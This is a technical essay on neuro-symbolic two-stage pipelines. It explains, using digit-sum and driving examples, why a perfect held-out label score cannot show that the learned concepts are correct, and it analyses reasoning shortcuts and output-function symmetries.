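# What held-out label accuracy can certify about intermediate concepts in two-stage learned pipelines

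## Two-stage pipelines and the held-out label check

A two-stage pipeline is a machine-learning model that computes its answer from an intermediate description of the input. The first stage turns raw data, such as the pixels of a photograph, into a few named values called *concepts*, such as "digit 3", "red light" or "pedestrian". The second stage computes the answer, called the *label*, from the concepts alone. Engineers like this design because people can read the concepts, and because an existing rule, such as addition or a traffic regulation, can serve as the second stage.

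Developers mostly score such a model by its *label accuracy*, the share of examples not used in training that it labels correctly. *Concept accuracy*, the share of its concepts that match the true ones, is a separate measure, and in many projects nobody has the data to compute it.

### Two running examples

The digit example comes from Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Probabilistic Logic Programming in DeepProbLog*. They trained a network on pairs of images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, with only the sum of the two digits as the label. An image of a 3 paired with an image of a 5 has the label 8, and the training data doesn't record which digits produced it. There are 100 ordered pairs of digits and 19 possible sums, so most labels fit several pairs. A sum of 0 fits only (0, 0), but a sum of 10 fits nine pairs, from (1, 9) to (9, 1), and the label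 gives no reason to prefer any of them, as *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) points out. A coarser label for the same images is the parity of the sum, 1 if odd and 0 if even, a rule that also appears in *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (2025). Each parity value fits 50 of the 100 pairs.

In the driving example, the input is a dashcam image and the label is "stop" or "go". The car must stop if there is a red light or a pedestrian. The images come from BDD-OIA, a dataset of 22,924 five-second clips that Xu, Yang and colleagues selected for crowded streets (*Explainable Object-induced Action Decision for Autonomous Vehicles*, 2020). Crowd workers marked each clip for four driving actions and 21 possible explanations, such as "traffic light is red". *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues,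 2026), an overview of the field, reduces the task to the single stop-or-go decision and a few yes-or-no concepts, which is enough for the argument.

### Notation

The input is x, and g denotes the true concepts in it. For example, g = (3, 5) for a pair of digit images, and g = (1, 0) for a scene with a red light and no pedestrian. The *concept extractor* f is the learned first stage, nearly always a neural network. It maps x to predicted concepts c = f(x). Strictly, f outputs a probability for every possible value, and c is the most probable one. In the digit example, the same network processes each image separately, which makes it a *shared extractor*. In the driving example, one network processes the whole scene and outputs all the concepts.

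The *output function* β maps concepts to the label, y = β(c). For the digits, β(c₁, c₂) is c₁ + c₂ or the parity of that sum. For the car, β(c_red, c_ped) is "stop" if either value is 1 and "go" if both are 0.

The *support*, supp(G), is the set of concept combinations that occur in the data. Pairing digits at random gives a support of all 100 pairs, with enough examples. Footage shot only on motorways would probably contain no combination with a pedestrian, so no score on that footage could test how the model handles pedestrians.

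A *relabelling* α maps the true concepts to the ones the model predicts. If images that show g lead the extractor to output c, then α(g) = c. The intended relabelling is the identity, α(g) = g. (An extractor may also treat two images with the same true concepts differently. In that case α(g) is a probability distribution over predicted concepts.) A relabelling leaves every observed label right when

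β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in supp(G).

The identity always satisfies this equation. Any other α that satisfies it is a *reasoning shortcut*. In *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023) first formally defined a reasoning shortcut as a model that fits the training labels as well as any model of its kind can, but whose concepts differ from the true ones. More data of the same sort does not remove the shortcut, because there is no label error left to reduce.

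### Where the second stage comes from

In the simplest arrangement people write the output function down in advance and only the extractor learns. DeepProbLog, the system that Manhaeve and colleagues built, works this way. A programmer states the rule for addition in a logic language, and a neural network supplies the digits. Training needs a way to pass the error on the sum back to the network, and probability provides it:

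p(y | x) = Σ p(c | x), summed over all c with β(c) = y.

The probability of the label 10 is the total probability that the network gives to the nine pairs that add up to 10. Training raises this total, regardless of how it is divided among the nine pairs. Knowing the rule greatly reduces the amount of training data needed. With 30,000 training examples, Manhaeve and colleagues measured a label accuracy of 97.2% for the pipeline, compared with 93.5% for an ordinary network that predicted the sum directly from the images. With 300 examples, the pipeline averaged 67% and the ordinary network 24%, though the pipeline's accuracy varied widely between runs.

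Often no one can write down the rule that maps concepts to labels, so the output function has to be learned too. If annotators have marked the true concepts in the training examples, the extractor can learn to predict those concepts while the output function learns to predict labels from them. Concept bottleneck models are the best-known models of this type. Xu and colleagues built a similar network that predicts actions and explanations in parallel from the same image features, with a training loss that adds the errors on both. They found that training the network to predict explanations improved its action predictions.

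The remaining arrangement has a learned output function and no concept labels, so errors in the two stages can cancel out. Suppose an extractor outputs 1 for "red light" exactly when there is no red light. Under the fixed traffic rule, the car then stops when there is no red light, and the label score drops. A learned output function can instead learn to treat 0 as the signal to stop and get every label right. Because the same first-stage error affects the label score under one arrangement but not the other, any claim about what a label score proves has to specify the arrangement.

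The usual reason for doing without concept labels is that annotation is expensive. In BDD-OIA, labelling four yes-or-no actions per clip takes about 92,000 judgements, and labelling the 21 explanations takes about 481,000 more. The resulting labels can also be unreliable. *VLMs Guided Interpretable Decision Making for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes the BDD-OIA explanations as often vague or inaccurate and shows a scene labelled "traffic light is green" in which no traffic light is visible. Mistakes in such annotations carry over into any concept accuracy measured against them. Most practitioners have no near-complete set of correct concept labels to check against. The digit example is unusual because MNIST has a correct label for practically every digit, and researchers deliberately withhold these labels during training so they can compute concept accuracy afterwards.

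### What a held-out set detects

A held-out set is labelled data that developers keep out of training and use only for scoring. Developers usually keep two such sets, a validation set for choosing settings such as the learning rate and a test set for the final score. For the digit sums, Manhaeve and colleagues used up to 29,500 pairs for training, 500 for validation and 5,000 for testing. *Development and testing of an image transformer for explainable autonomous driving systems* (2021) splits BDD-OIA into 16,082 training, 2,270 validation and 4,572 test images.

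Researchers measure accuracy on held-out examples because a large network can memorise its training examples. In the extreme case, a look-up table that stores every training pair of images with its sum has 100% accuracy on the training set. It has no entry for a new pair, and the best fixed guess is 9, the most common sum, which gives a held-out accuracy of only about 10%.

A good held-out score can also be strong evidence that a model's label error rate is low. If the model labels all 5,000 randomly drawn test pairs correctly, its error rate on further pairs from the same source is below about 0.06%, with 95% confidence.

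It is much weaker evidence for the concepts, because a wrong relabelling is nothing like memorisation. The look-up table fails on new images because it ties each answer to one particular image. A relabelling ties a whole class of images to the wrong concept, and a new image of that class goes to the same wrong concept as the old ones did. Consider a driving model whose "red light" output switches on for red lights and for pedestrians alike, and whose "pedestrian" output never switches on at all:

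| Scene | True (red, pedestrian) | Predicted (red, pedestrian) | Model's label | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | go | go |
| Red light only | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | stop | stop |
| Pedestrian only | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | stop | stop |
| Both | (1, 1) | (1, 0) | stop | stop |

Label accuracy is 100%, but three of the eight concept values are wrong, so concept accuracy is 62.5% if the four kinds of scene are equally common. The table covers every possible combination, so a larger or more varied test set would not expose the errors. Marconato and colleagues stress in their overview that the ambiguity persists even with exhaustive, noise-free data and a correct rule.

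### Names and meanings

The output in the table is named "red light", but it actually means "red light or pedestrian". Whoever wrote the rule chose the name. In ordinary logic programming, that would be enough to fix the meaning, since a symbol there means whatever the programmer uses it for. The overview warns that researchers and users are likely to assume the same of learned concepts.

Harnad (1990) raised this worry before these systems existed. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, he asked how the symbols in a formal system could have meaning of their own, rather than meaning borrowed from the people who interpret them. He compared this to learning Chinese from a Chinese/Chinese dictionary alone, where every definition leads only to more symbols. He was criticizing purely symbolic AI, and he proposed a hybrid system, built from the bottom up, in which the names of categories are grounded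 in sensory representations.

Neuro-symbolic systems, in which a neural network feeds a logical rule, look like that hybrid. For some years the field largely took the grounding for granted. *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts* (2023) describes a loose consensus that a correct rule would ensure good concepts and that bad ones were artefacts of learning. This assumption fails in the driving model. Its concepts are connected to the camera image, as Harnad wanted, but the rule and the labels don't determine what that connection is.

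### Why the concepts matter when the label is right

Marconato and colleagues state that a reasoning shortcut does no harm when the only goal is accurate labels that obey the rule. For example, confusing pedestrians with red lights does no harm if a car only has to stop or go under the original rule, on streets like those in its data. The shortcut becomes harmful when someone relies on the concepts themselves.

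Explanation is the most obvious case. When the car stops for a pedestrian, the pipeline outputs "red light" as the reason, even if the street has no traffic light. Passengers and engineers both get a false explanation. Xu and colleagues say one advantage of pipelines is that investigators can examine each module after a failure and assess how it contributed. An investigator who trusts this model's concept names would look in the wrong place.

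Reuse, a large part of why people build pipelines, is the second purpose that wrong concepts defeat. Manhaeve and colleagues reused their digit network, trained on single-digit sums, in a program that adds two-digit numbers. Without further training it reached 93.4%, which they judged not significantly different from the 95.2% of a network trained on the new task. The driving model would fare worse. Marconato and colleagues imagine moving its extractor, unchanged since its perfect score on the original task, into an autonomous ambulance with an added rule that the vehicle may cross red lights in an emergency. On an emergency run with a pedestrian in the road, the extractor outputs "red light, no pedestrian", and the new rule, though sensible, gives "go".

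Formal verification is also affected, though less visibly. A verifier is a program that tries to prove that a model has a stated property, such as that the vehicle always stops when there is a pedestrian on the road. The property can't refer to pedestrians directly, so the engineer has to state it in terms of the concept, requiring the label to be "stop" whenever c_ped = 1. In the ambulance c_ped is never 1, so the property holds and the proof is valid, even though the vehicle keeps driving towards the pedestrian.

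## What a perfect label score proves

Suppose a pipeline labels all 10,000 examples in a held-out set correctly. This is evidence that it will also label new examples correctly, and we can use elementary statistics to calculate how much error could remain. We can conclude that it has learned the intended concepts only if a label determines the concepts behind it, which is usually not the case under addition or the traffic rule.

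### From the test set to new labels

Let p be the true label error rate, the share of all examples from the same source that the model would label wrongly. If the n held-out examples are independent draws from that source, the model labels each one correctly with probability 1 − p, and all of them correctly with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The larger p is, the less likely a perfect score becomes. The upper limit on p is the value at which a perfect score would have had only a 5% chance:

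(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, which gives p ≈ 3/n. For n = 10,000 the limit is 0.0003, or three errors per 10,000 examples. Here, "95% confidence" means only that a model with a higher error rate would have had less than a 5% chance of a perfect score.

The bound holds for any kind of model if the examples are independent. Ten thousand frames from a handful of drives carry much less information than ten thousand separate scenes. The bound also doesn't hold if developers used the held-out set to choose among models. It limits only the average error. Suppose the model always mislabels one kind of scene, which occurs once in 5,000 examples, and makes no other errors. Its error rate is 0.0002, which is within the limit, and it would still get a perfect score on ten thousand independent examples about 14% of the time.

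The same formula would apply to concept errors if predicted concepts were compared with the true ones on n examples, but a label score doesn't include that comparison.

### From labels to concepts

Write g(x) for the true concepts in the input x, and call a full set of concept values, such as (3, 5), a concept vector. For a fixed output function β, Marconato and colleagues show in their overview that a pipeline is optimal on labels exactly when

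β(f(x)) = β(g(x)) for every input x in the data.

"Optimal" means that no other extractor would give the correct labels a higher probability. Training raises the average log probability of the correct label over the examples. A log probability is never above 0, and it equals 0 only when the probability is 1. The average therefore reaches its maximum exactly when, for every image, the extractor puts all its probability on concept vectors that β maps to the correct label. Marconato, Bontempo and colleagues (2023) had already proved the result in this form for DeepProbLog in *Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning*.

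Suppose that β gives the same label to two different concept vectors, c and c′, and that images showing c occur in the data. Define an extractor f that outputs c′ for every image showing c and the true concepts for every other image. Since β(c′) = β(c), the pipeline still labels every image correctly, so f is optimal even though it is wrong about every image showing c. This proves that the labels do not determine the extractor, a property the overview calls non-identifiability.

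The argument does not depend on the sample size n, because the proof compares two extractors on every image the source could produce, which amounts to having infinite data. Its other assumptions also favour the label check, since the rule is correct, the labels contain no mistakes, and each image shows definite concepts. The only assumption that works against the check is that the network can learn any mapping from images to concepts. In some tasks, restricting the extractor makes the inference from labels to concepts valid.

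Without such restrictions, the inference is safe only if no two concept vectors in the data share a label. This is impossible for the digits, whose 100 pairs have only 19 possible sums, and for the car, which has only two actions for four kinds of scene.

A perfect score still proves that the concepts lead to the right label. An extractor with perfect labels may read the pair (3, 5) as (4, 4) or (8, 0), but it can't read it as (3, 6). If only one concept vector fits the label, as with the sums 0 and 18 and the label "go", the concepts must be correct too. For the other 98 digit pairs, a wrong pair with the right sum must have both digits wrong, because changing only one digit would change the sum. So an extractor that sees both images together can have 100% label accuracy and, if all pairs are equally common, 2% concept accuracy.

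*A Learnability Analysis on Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (2025) reaches the same boundary by treating the task as a constraint satisfaction problem, which means assigning values to unknowns without breaking any rule. Each unknown is a cluster of inputs that the network treats alike, its possible values are the concept values, and each labelled example is a constraint. The task is learnable exactly when the problem has a single solution. If it has several, the expected error grows with how much they differ. In the digit example, every solution assigns the same values to a pair of zeros, but different solutions assign different values to a 3 and a 5. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) likewise calls a problem shortcut-free when the intended mapping is the only valid one. An engineer can test for this before training, since the test needs only the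 rule and the combinations that will occur.

### Counting the shortcuts

In their 2023 paper on reasoning shortcuts, Marconato and colleagues derived a formula for how many wrong concept relabellings would still give a perfect label score. The formula assumes that every concept combination occurs in the data and that the extractor can learn any relabelling.

Suppose M concept vectors share a label. To keep the label right, a relabelling may send each of them to any of the M, itself included. That gives M choices for each of M vectors, or M^M ways in total. The choices for one label don't affect those for another, so the numbers multiply. If M(y) is the number of concept vectors with the label y, then

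number of relabellings with perfect labels = ∏ M(y)^M(y), multiplied over all labels y.

One of these relabellings is the identity and the rest are shortcuts.

The exclusive or (XOR) of two bits is small enough to work through in full. Its label is 0 if the bits are equal and 1 if they differ, so two concept vectors fit each label. There are four ways to relabel each of these pairs:

| Way of relabelling | Label 0: (0,0) and (1,1) become | Label 1: (0,1) and (1,0) become |
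|---|---|---|
| Keep both | (0,0) and (1,1) | (0,1) and (1,0) |
| Swap them | (1,1) and (0,0) | (1,0) and (0,1) |
| Merge into one | (0,0) and (0,0) | (0,1) and (0,1) |
| Merge into the other | (1,1) and (1,1) | (1,0) and (1,0) |

Any entry in the middle column can be combined with any entry in the right-hand column, which gives 2² · 2² = 16 relabellings. Keeping both pairs unchanged is the identity, and the other 15 relabellings are shortcuts. Swapping both pairs flips every bit, so the extractor reads each 0 as a 1 and each 1 as a 0, which is an example of value symmetry. Keeping the label-0 pair and swapping the label-1 pair exchanges the positions of the two bits, which is an example of argument symmetry.

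Under the traffic rule, three kinds of scene have the label "stop" and one has the label "go". This gives 3³ · 1¹ = 27 relabellings, of which 26 are shortcuts. The driving model that reports a red light in every "stop" scene uses one of these shortcuts.

For the sum of two digits, one pair gives 0, two pairs give 1, and so on up to ten pairs for 9. The numbers then fall again to one pair for 18. Every group size from 1 to 9 therefore occurs twice, and 10 occurs once:

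(1¹ · 2² · 3³ · … · 9⁹)² · 10¹⁰ ≈ (2.16 × 10³⁴)² · 10¹⁰ ≈ 4.7 × 10⁷⁸.

This number applies to a network that takes both images together as input and outputs both digits. Manhaeve and colleagues use a shared extractor, applied to each image separately, which can produce only a tiny fraction of these relabellings.

The next table compares the three tasks, and the parity of the digit sum, with the number of relabellings that would exist if nobody checked the labels. The last column gives the lowest concept accuracy compatible with a perfect label score when all combinations are equally common.

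| Task | All relabellings | With perfect labels | Lowest concept accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| XOR of two bits | 256 | 16 | 0% |
| Red light or pedestrian | 256 | 27 | 37.5% |
| Sum of two digits | 10²⁰⁰ | 4.7 × 10⁷⁸ | 2% |
| Parity of the digit sum | 10²⁰⁰ | 7.9 × 10¹⁶⁹ | 0% |

The label check on digit sums eliminates nearly all of the 10²⁰⁰ relabellings, but far too many remain to search. The number of remaining relabellings is also a poor measure of harm. The traffic rule allows more relabellings than XOR but protects the concepts better, because an empty street can't be misread and a scene with both hazards must be read as having at least one of them.

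Realistic rules produce much larger numbers. Marconato and colleagues applied the formula to a set of rules for the "forward" and "stop" actions in BDD-OIA. One combination of the relevant concepts leads to neither action, 7 lead to "forward" and 280 lead to "stop". The formula therefore gives a count of 7⁷ · 280²⁸⁰, a number with 692 digits.

These figures cover only extractors that give one answer per concept vector. If two relabellings give perfect labels, a model that mixes their outputs in any proportion can too, at least in systems that reason with probabilities, so two solutions generate infinitely many. DeepProbLog can't express every mixture because it predicts each concept independently. Switching to a different neuro-symbolic system doesn't reduce the count. Logic Tensor Networks, for example, replace true and false with degrees of truth, but once the concepts are certain, they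 apply the same rule as DeepProbLog and allow the same shortcuts.

### How wrong the concepts can be

Counting shortcuts treats them all alike, whether they confuse one rare scene or every scene. In *Analysis for Abductive Learning and Neural-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts*, Yang, Wei and colleagues (2024) measure their severity using the logarithmic loss, which is −ln of the probability that a model assigns to the correct answer. This loss is 0 when the model is certain and right, and grows without limit as that probability approaches 0. The shortcut risk is the loss on the concepts minus the loss on the labels.

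In a scene with a red light and no pedestrian, the correct concept vector is (1, 0). The extractor assigns probability 1 to the red light, so "stop" has probability 1 and the label loss is −ln 1 = 0, regardless of the pedestrian output. If the extractor assigns probability q to (1, 0) and the rest to (1, 1), the concept loss is −ln q. This loss is 0.7 for q = 0.5 and 6.9 for q = 0.001, and it grows without bound as q approaches 0.

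Yang and colleagues prove that if the network can learn any mapping and the rule allows more than one concept vector for some observed label, then some extractor has a label loss of zero and a concept loss that grows without bound. They measure this ambiguity by the complexity of the knowledge base, which is their term for the rule. The complexity is the number of concept vectors that conflict with an example's label, averaged over the data. With C possible concept vectors, it reaches its maximum of C − 1 when every observed label allows only one vector, and the result holds whenever it is lower.

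For XOR, every label conflicts with two of the four vectors, so the complexity is 2 and the maximum is 3. For the traffic rule with equally common scenes, the complexity is only 1.5, since "stop" conflicts with just one vector. For digit sums, it is 93.3 out of a maximum of 99. The theorem applies equally to all three because it requires only that the complexity be below the maximum.

The measure depends on the data as well as the rule. Yang and colleagues illustrate this with two digit-addition datasets of one example each. The label determines both digits when the example is 0 + 0 = 0, but when it is 0 + 1 = 1, either image could be the 0.

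A few scenes can make the average loss unbounded, because the logarithm penalises confident mistakes without limit. The paper describes the extractor in the theorem as wrong about the concepts in every sample, but the theorem doesn't require this. In the driving example, the extractor must get the concepts for an empty street right, and the average loss still goes to infinity because of the other scenes. Unlike the loss, the share of wrong concepts has an upper limit, which the lowest accuracies in the table show.

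Developers can estimate the complexity from labels alone, and in the same analysis Yang and colleagues bound the error of that estimate. For 10,000 digit sums, the estimate is within about 1.3 of the true value with 95% confidence. A larger sample lets developers measure the ambiguity more precisely but doesn't reduce it. Yang and colleagues also derive upper limits on the shortcut risk for extractors that satisfy extra assumptions, such as earlier training on annotated concepts. Part of each limit shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of training examples, but the parts that depend on the rule and on the type of extractor remain however large N becomes.

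### Why fresh data from the same source doesn't help

Unlike a memorised answer, a shortcut works as well on new images from the same source as on old ones. The new images contain only combinations from the support, and the shortcut gives the correct label for all of them. Its true label error rate is therefore zero, and the 3/n bound holds for it.

Evidence favours one hypothesis over another only if it is more likely under the first than under the second. An extractor with the intended concepts would label all 10,000 held-out examples correctly, and so would an extractor with a shortcut. The perfect score has probability 1 under both hypotheses, so it does not change the odds between them.

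For XOR, suppose we initially consider all 256 relabellings equally likely. A perfect score on data with all four combinations rules out 240 of them and raises the probability of the identity from 1/256 to 1/16. A handful of examples is enough to do this, and the probability is still 1/16 after a million more correct labels.

Data from a different source can help expose a shortcut if it includes combinations that were missing from the original data and that the shortcut gets wrong. In one version of the digit task that Marconato and colleagues use, the even digits occur only in the sums 0 + 6, 2 + 8, 4 + 6 and 4 + 8. A shared extractor can read 0 as 5, 2 as 7, 4 as 9, 6 as 1 and 8 as 3, and still get all four sums right. The pipeline would also score perfectly on new images of the same pairs. Pairing an image of a 0 with an image of a 2 would expose the error, since the pipeline would answer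 12 instead of 2.

### Could training find the right concepts anyway?

The proof shows that shortcuts exist among the optimal solutions, but a trained network might still learn the intended concepts. Marconato and colleagues accept this in their overview, though they add that researchers have found shortcuts in many standard benchmarks.

They also write that there is no reason for training to favour one concept mapping over another, which seems too strong. The label loss is the same for all optimal solutions, but the network's architecture, its starting weights and any earlier training on other images could make some solutions easier to reach. For the digits, most of the 4.7 × 10⁷⁸ relabellings are plausibly hard to learn, because a network would have to recognise both digits and then replace them with two others that have the same sum. The argument is weaker for the car, where an output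 that switches on for anything that requires stopping may be no harder to learn than two separate detectors.

Someone who accepts such an argument has a reason to trust the concepts, but that reason comes from their beliefs about networks and images, and they would have had it before seeing the score. They can't use the score to tell whether this particular network is an exception, but they can check its concepts directly. If the predicted concepts are right in all of 300 independently drawn scenes, the 3/n formula puts the share of scenes with any wrong concept below about 1%, a conclusion that 10,000 correct labels don't support.

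## Symmetric output functions and the mislabellings they hide

A symmetry of a function is a change to the concepts that never changes the label. XOR has two symmetries, swapping the two bits and flipping both of them, so both changes are shortcuts. Many everyday rules also have symmetries, and each one lets some extractors get the concepts wrong throughout the data while every label stays right.

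### Argument symmetry and value symmetry

An output function of two concepts has *argument symmetry* if the label stays the same when the concepts exchange positions:

β(c₁, c₂) = β(c₂, c₁) for all c₁ and c₂.

The traffic rule is symmetric because "red light or pedestrian" means the same as "pedestrian or red light". With more than two concepts, swapping some of them may leave the output unchanged while swapping others changes it.

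*Value symmetry* concerns the values at those positions. Let σ be a renaming, meaning a one-to-one map from the set of values to itself that changes at least one of them. The function has value symmetry if applying σ at every position leaves the label the same:

β(σ(c₁), σ(c₂)) = β(c₁, c₂) for every (c₁, c₂) in the support.

XOR has both symmetries. Flipping both bits doesn't change whether they are equal, and XOR depends only on that.

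A sum of digits has argument symmetry but, if all digit pairs occur, no value symmetry. Suppose a renaming σ of the digits left every sum unchanged. Two images of the same digit a have the label 2a, and after renaming they add up to 2σ(a), so σ(a) = a. This holds for every digit, so σ changes nothing. The proof relies on pairs of equal digits, and the version of the task with only four sums of even digits has none, which is why a renaming could go unnoticed there.

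### Which extractors can exploit them

A shared extractor can exploit value symmetry but not argument symmetry. It processes each image separately, so if it labels a handwritten 3 as a 5, it does so in both positions and in every pair, which amounts to renaming the digit. To swap positions, it would have to output the second image's digit when given only the first.

An extractor that receives the whole input can exploit both. In the driving model, the "red light" output could respond to pedestrians and the "pedestrian" output to red lights. The car would still stop and go correctly, but both concepts would be wrong in every scene with exactly one hazard. Concept accuracy would be 50% if the four kinds of scene were equally common. A network that received both digit images and swapped their digits would be right only for the ten pairs of equal digits, a concept accuracy of 10%.

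Some pipelines use a separate network for each position. These networks can't exchange positions either, but each can have its own renaming. If the label is the parity of three bits, for example, separate networks can learn to flip the first two bits, which leaves the label unchanged. A shared extractor would have to flip all three, which changes every label.

### A catalogue of output functions

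The table below assumes that every combination of concepts occurs in the data. Its last column counts the relabellings, including the intended one, that a shared extractor could apply without changing any label.

| Output function | Argument symmetry | Value symmetry | Relabellings open to a shared extractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| OR of two bits | yes | no | 1 |
| XOR of two bits | yes | yes | 2 |
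| Same or different, two digits | yes | yes | 3,628,800 |
| Valid Sudoku grid | for some exchanges | yes | 362,880 |
| Successor modulo 3 | no | yes | 3 |
| Sum of two digits | yes | no | 1 |
| Parity of the sum of two digits | yes | yes | 19,531,250 |

When both positions share an extractor, OR rules out misreading either value. The only pair with the label 0 is (0, 0), so the extractor has to read 0 as 0, and the pair (1, 1) then forces it to read 1 as 1. A network that sees the whole scene can still get every label right while exchanging the positions or reporting every hazard as a red light. The second of these mislabellings merges three kinds of scene into one, so it isn't a renaming.

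For XOR, a shared extractor has exactly one shortcut, the flip, which swaps 0 and 1. If the extractor output the same bit for every image, all the predicted labels would be 0, and half of them would be wrong.

The label "same or different" depends only on whether the two digits are equal, so any one-to-one renaming of the digits preserves it. All 10! = 3,628,800 ways of naming the ten digits therefore give perfect labels. Of these, 1,334,961 get every digit wrong, and the average one gets a single digit right, the same as guessing. Merging two digits would lower label accuracy, because the model would call a pair of them "same". A network can therefore learn from these labels to tell the ten shapes apart, but not which digit each shape represents.

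Using a separate network for each position would not make this worse. In *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries*, Xin Xu (2026; not the Xu of the BDD-OIA dataset) proves that the two networks must use the same renaming. Two images of a 3 have the label "same", so both networks must give a 3 the same name.

A Sudoku grid is valid if no digit occurs twice in any row, column or 3 × 3 box. The rule only compares cells for equality, so a model that consistently renames the nine digits still judges every grid correctly. There are 9! = 362,880 ways to name them. Exchanging the top two rows or reflecting the grid in its diagonal also keeps a valid grid valid, but a network that reads one cell at a time can't use these argument symmetries.

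Using 81 separate networks, one for each cell, does not add many more ways to mislabel the digits. Another of Xu's results shows that all the cells must use the same renaming if, for any two cells in the same row, column or box and any two different digits, some valid grid has those digits in those cells. Xu checked this condition by computer for 4 × 4 grids. It also holds for the standard size, because renaming the digits of any valid grid can put any two different digits in the two cells.

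In the successor rule, the label is "yes" if the second value comes right after the first, with 0 coming after 2. Reading 0 as 1, 1 as 2 and 2 as 0 preserves every label, and so does the opposite rotation. Swapping the two positions doesn't, because 1 follows 0 but 0 doesn't follow 1. The rule therefore has value symmetry but no argument symmetry. Similarly, six rotations of the days of the week preserve every answer to "is this the day after that one?"

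A shared extractor has no shortcut when the label is the full digit sum. When the label is only the sum's parity, the extractor can either read every digit as any of the five digits with the same parity, or read every digit as any of the five with the opposite parity, which gives 2 · 5¹⁰ relabellings. Only 28,800 of these are one-to-one. The rest read at least two digits as the same digit. A typical one reads every even digit as 0 and every odd digit as 1, so its concept accuracy is 20% if the digits are equally common.

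### Random errors and systematic renamings

Real extractors also make scattered mistakes, which affect a label score quite differently than a renaming does. Parity is the easiest function to calculate with.

Suppose the label is the parity of k bits, and the extractor gets each bit wrong with probability e, independently of the others. The label is wrong when the number of wrong bits is odd, because wrong bits cancel in pairs. This cancelling is an example of *masking*. To find how often it fails, give each bit a score of +1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong. The average score of one bit is (1 − e) − e = 1 − 2e. The product of all k scores is +1 for an even number of errors and −1 for an odd number, and since the errors are independent, its average is (1 − 2e)ᵏ. The same average equals 1 minus twice the label error, so

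label error = (1 − (1 − 2e)ᵏ) / 2.

| Concept accuracy | Label accuracy, k = 2 | Label accuracy, k = 3 | Label accuracy, k = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 99% | 98.02% | 97.06% | 92.54% |
| 90% | 82% | 75.6% | 58.39% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1% | 98.02% | 2.94% | 92.54% |
| 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

With two bits, a label accuracy of 98.02% is consistent with a concept accuracy of either 99% or 1%, because an even power removes the sign of 1 − 2e. Label accuracy therefore cannot reveal a total flip when the number of bits is even. When the number is odd, a total flip makes every label wrong, which a developer would notice at once.

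When e is small, the label error is close to k · e, so a parity label magnifies random errors. With eight bits, an extractor that misreads one bit in a hundred mislabels about one example in thirteen. Random errors show up in the label because they seldom fall on an even number of bits in the same example, which would cancel them. If the extractor instead inverts the same two bits in every example, the errors always cancel and the label doesn't reveal them.

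Whether the errors are independent matters more here than the error rate. Suppose half of the image pairs come from a scanner that inverts black and white, and the extractor flips both bits in each of those pairs. Concept accuracy is then 50%. The formula for independent errors would predict a label accuracy of 50%, but the actual label accuracy is 100%.

Random errors affect the label less under other rules than under parity. Under OR, with the four combinations equally common, the label error is e − e²/2, about half of what XOR gives, because misreading the pedestrian makes no difference when the model has correctly seen a red light. For "same or different", suppose that all 100 digit pairs are equally common and that a misread digit is equally likely to be read as any of the other nine. A 1% digit error rate then causes a label error of only about 0.4%, because most pairs differ both before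 and after the error. An effect of that size can still be measured with a larger held-out set, but an exact renaming can't be detected that way.

### When exchanging two values is not enough

It's easy to see that XOR allows a flip, but symmetries are harder to see when the labels cover only some combinations, because they then depend on which combinations are covered. Takemura, Inoue and Nishino treat this case with algebra in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*. They list the kinds of image that occur, such as images of a 0, a 1 and a 2. A mapping assigns a value to each kind, so it is the relabelling of a shared extractor. They call a mapping valid if it gives the right label for everything in the data, and they mostly consider mappings that use every value exactly once.

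Their first test is the *discrimination property*. A task has this property if exchanging two values in a valid mapping never produces another valid mapping. For example, a task might use images of the digits 0 to 4, with labels for the pairs 0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1, 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 + 4 = 6. Exchanging 2 and 3 leaves the sum 2 + 3 at 5, but it turns 2 + 4 into 3 + 4 = 7, which contradicts the label 6.

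A task without shortcuts must have the discrimination property. If the intended mapping is the only valid one, exchanging two of its values must produce an invalid mapping. So if an engineer finds an exchange that keeps all the labels right, the task has at least one shortcut.

A task can have shortcuts even if exchanging two concept values always breaks its rules. In the successor task with three kinds of image, the second value must follow the first and the third must follow the second, with 0 following 2. The valid mappings are (0, 1, 2), (1, 2, 0) and (2, 0, 1). Exchanging any two values in any of these gives an invalid mapping. For example, exchanging 0 and 1 in (0, 1, 2) gives (1, 0, 2), which is invalid because 0 doesn't follow 1. The task therefore has the discrimination property, but it still has two shortcuts, which are rotations of the correct mapping and change all three values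 at once.

To cover such cases, Takemura and colleagues use the *automorphism group*, the set of all one-to-one maps from the values to themselves that turn every valid mapping into a valid mapping. For the successor task, the group consists of the identity and the two rotations. The *orbit* of a mapping is the set of mappings produced by applying each member of the group to it. All three valid mappings for the successor task lie in a single orbit.

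A group that contains only the identity doesn't rule out shortcuts either. Adding a rule to the successor task that the first kind of image is not a 2 excludes (2, 0, 1) and leaves (0, 1, 2) and (1, 2, 0). The forward rotation still turns (0, 1, 2) into (1, 2, 0), but it turns (1, 2, 0) into the excluded mapping, so it is no longer an automorphism. Neither is the backward rotation, which turns (0, 1, 2) into the excluded mapping. The task now has the discrimination property and no symmetry of values other than the identity, but it still has one shortcut, (1, 2, 0). Takemura and colleagues acknowledge this gap and call a full account of sufficient conditions the most pressing open question.

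### Orbits and disconnected components

They describe two mechanisms that produce shortcuts, and what it takes to remove a shortcut depends on which mechanism produced it. The successor task is their example of a single orbit. If someone annotates one kind of image, say by confirming that the first kind is a 0, the other two values follow.

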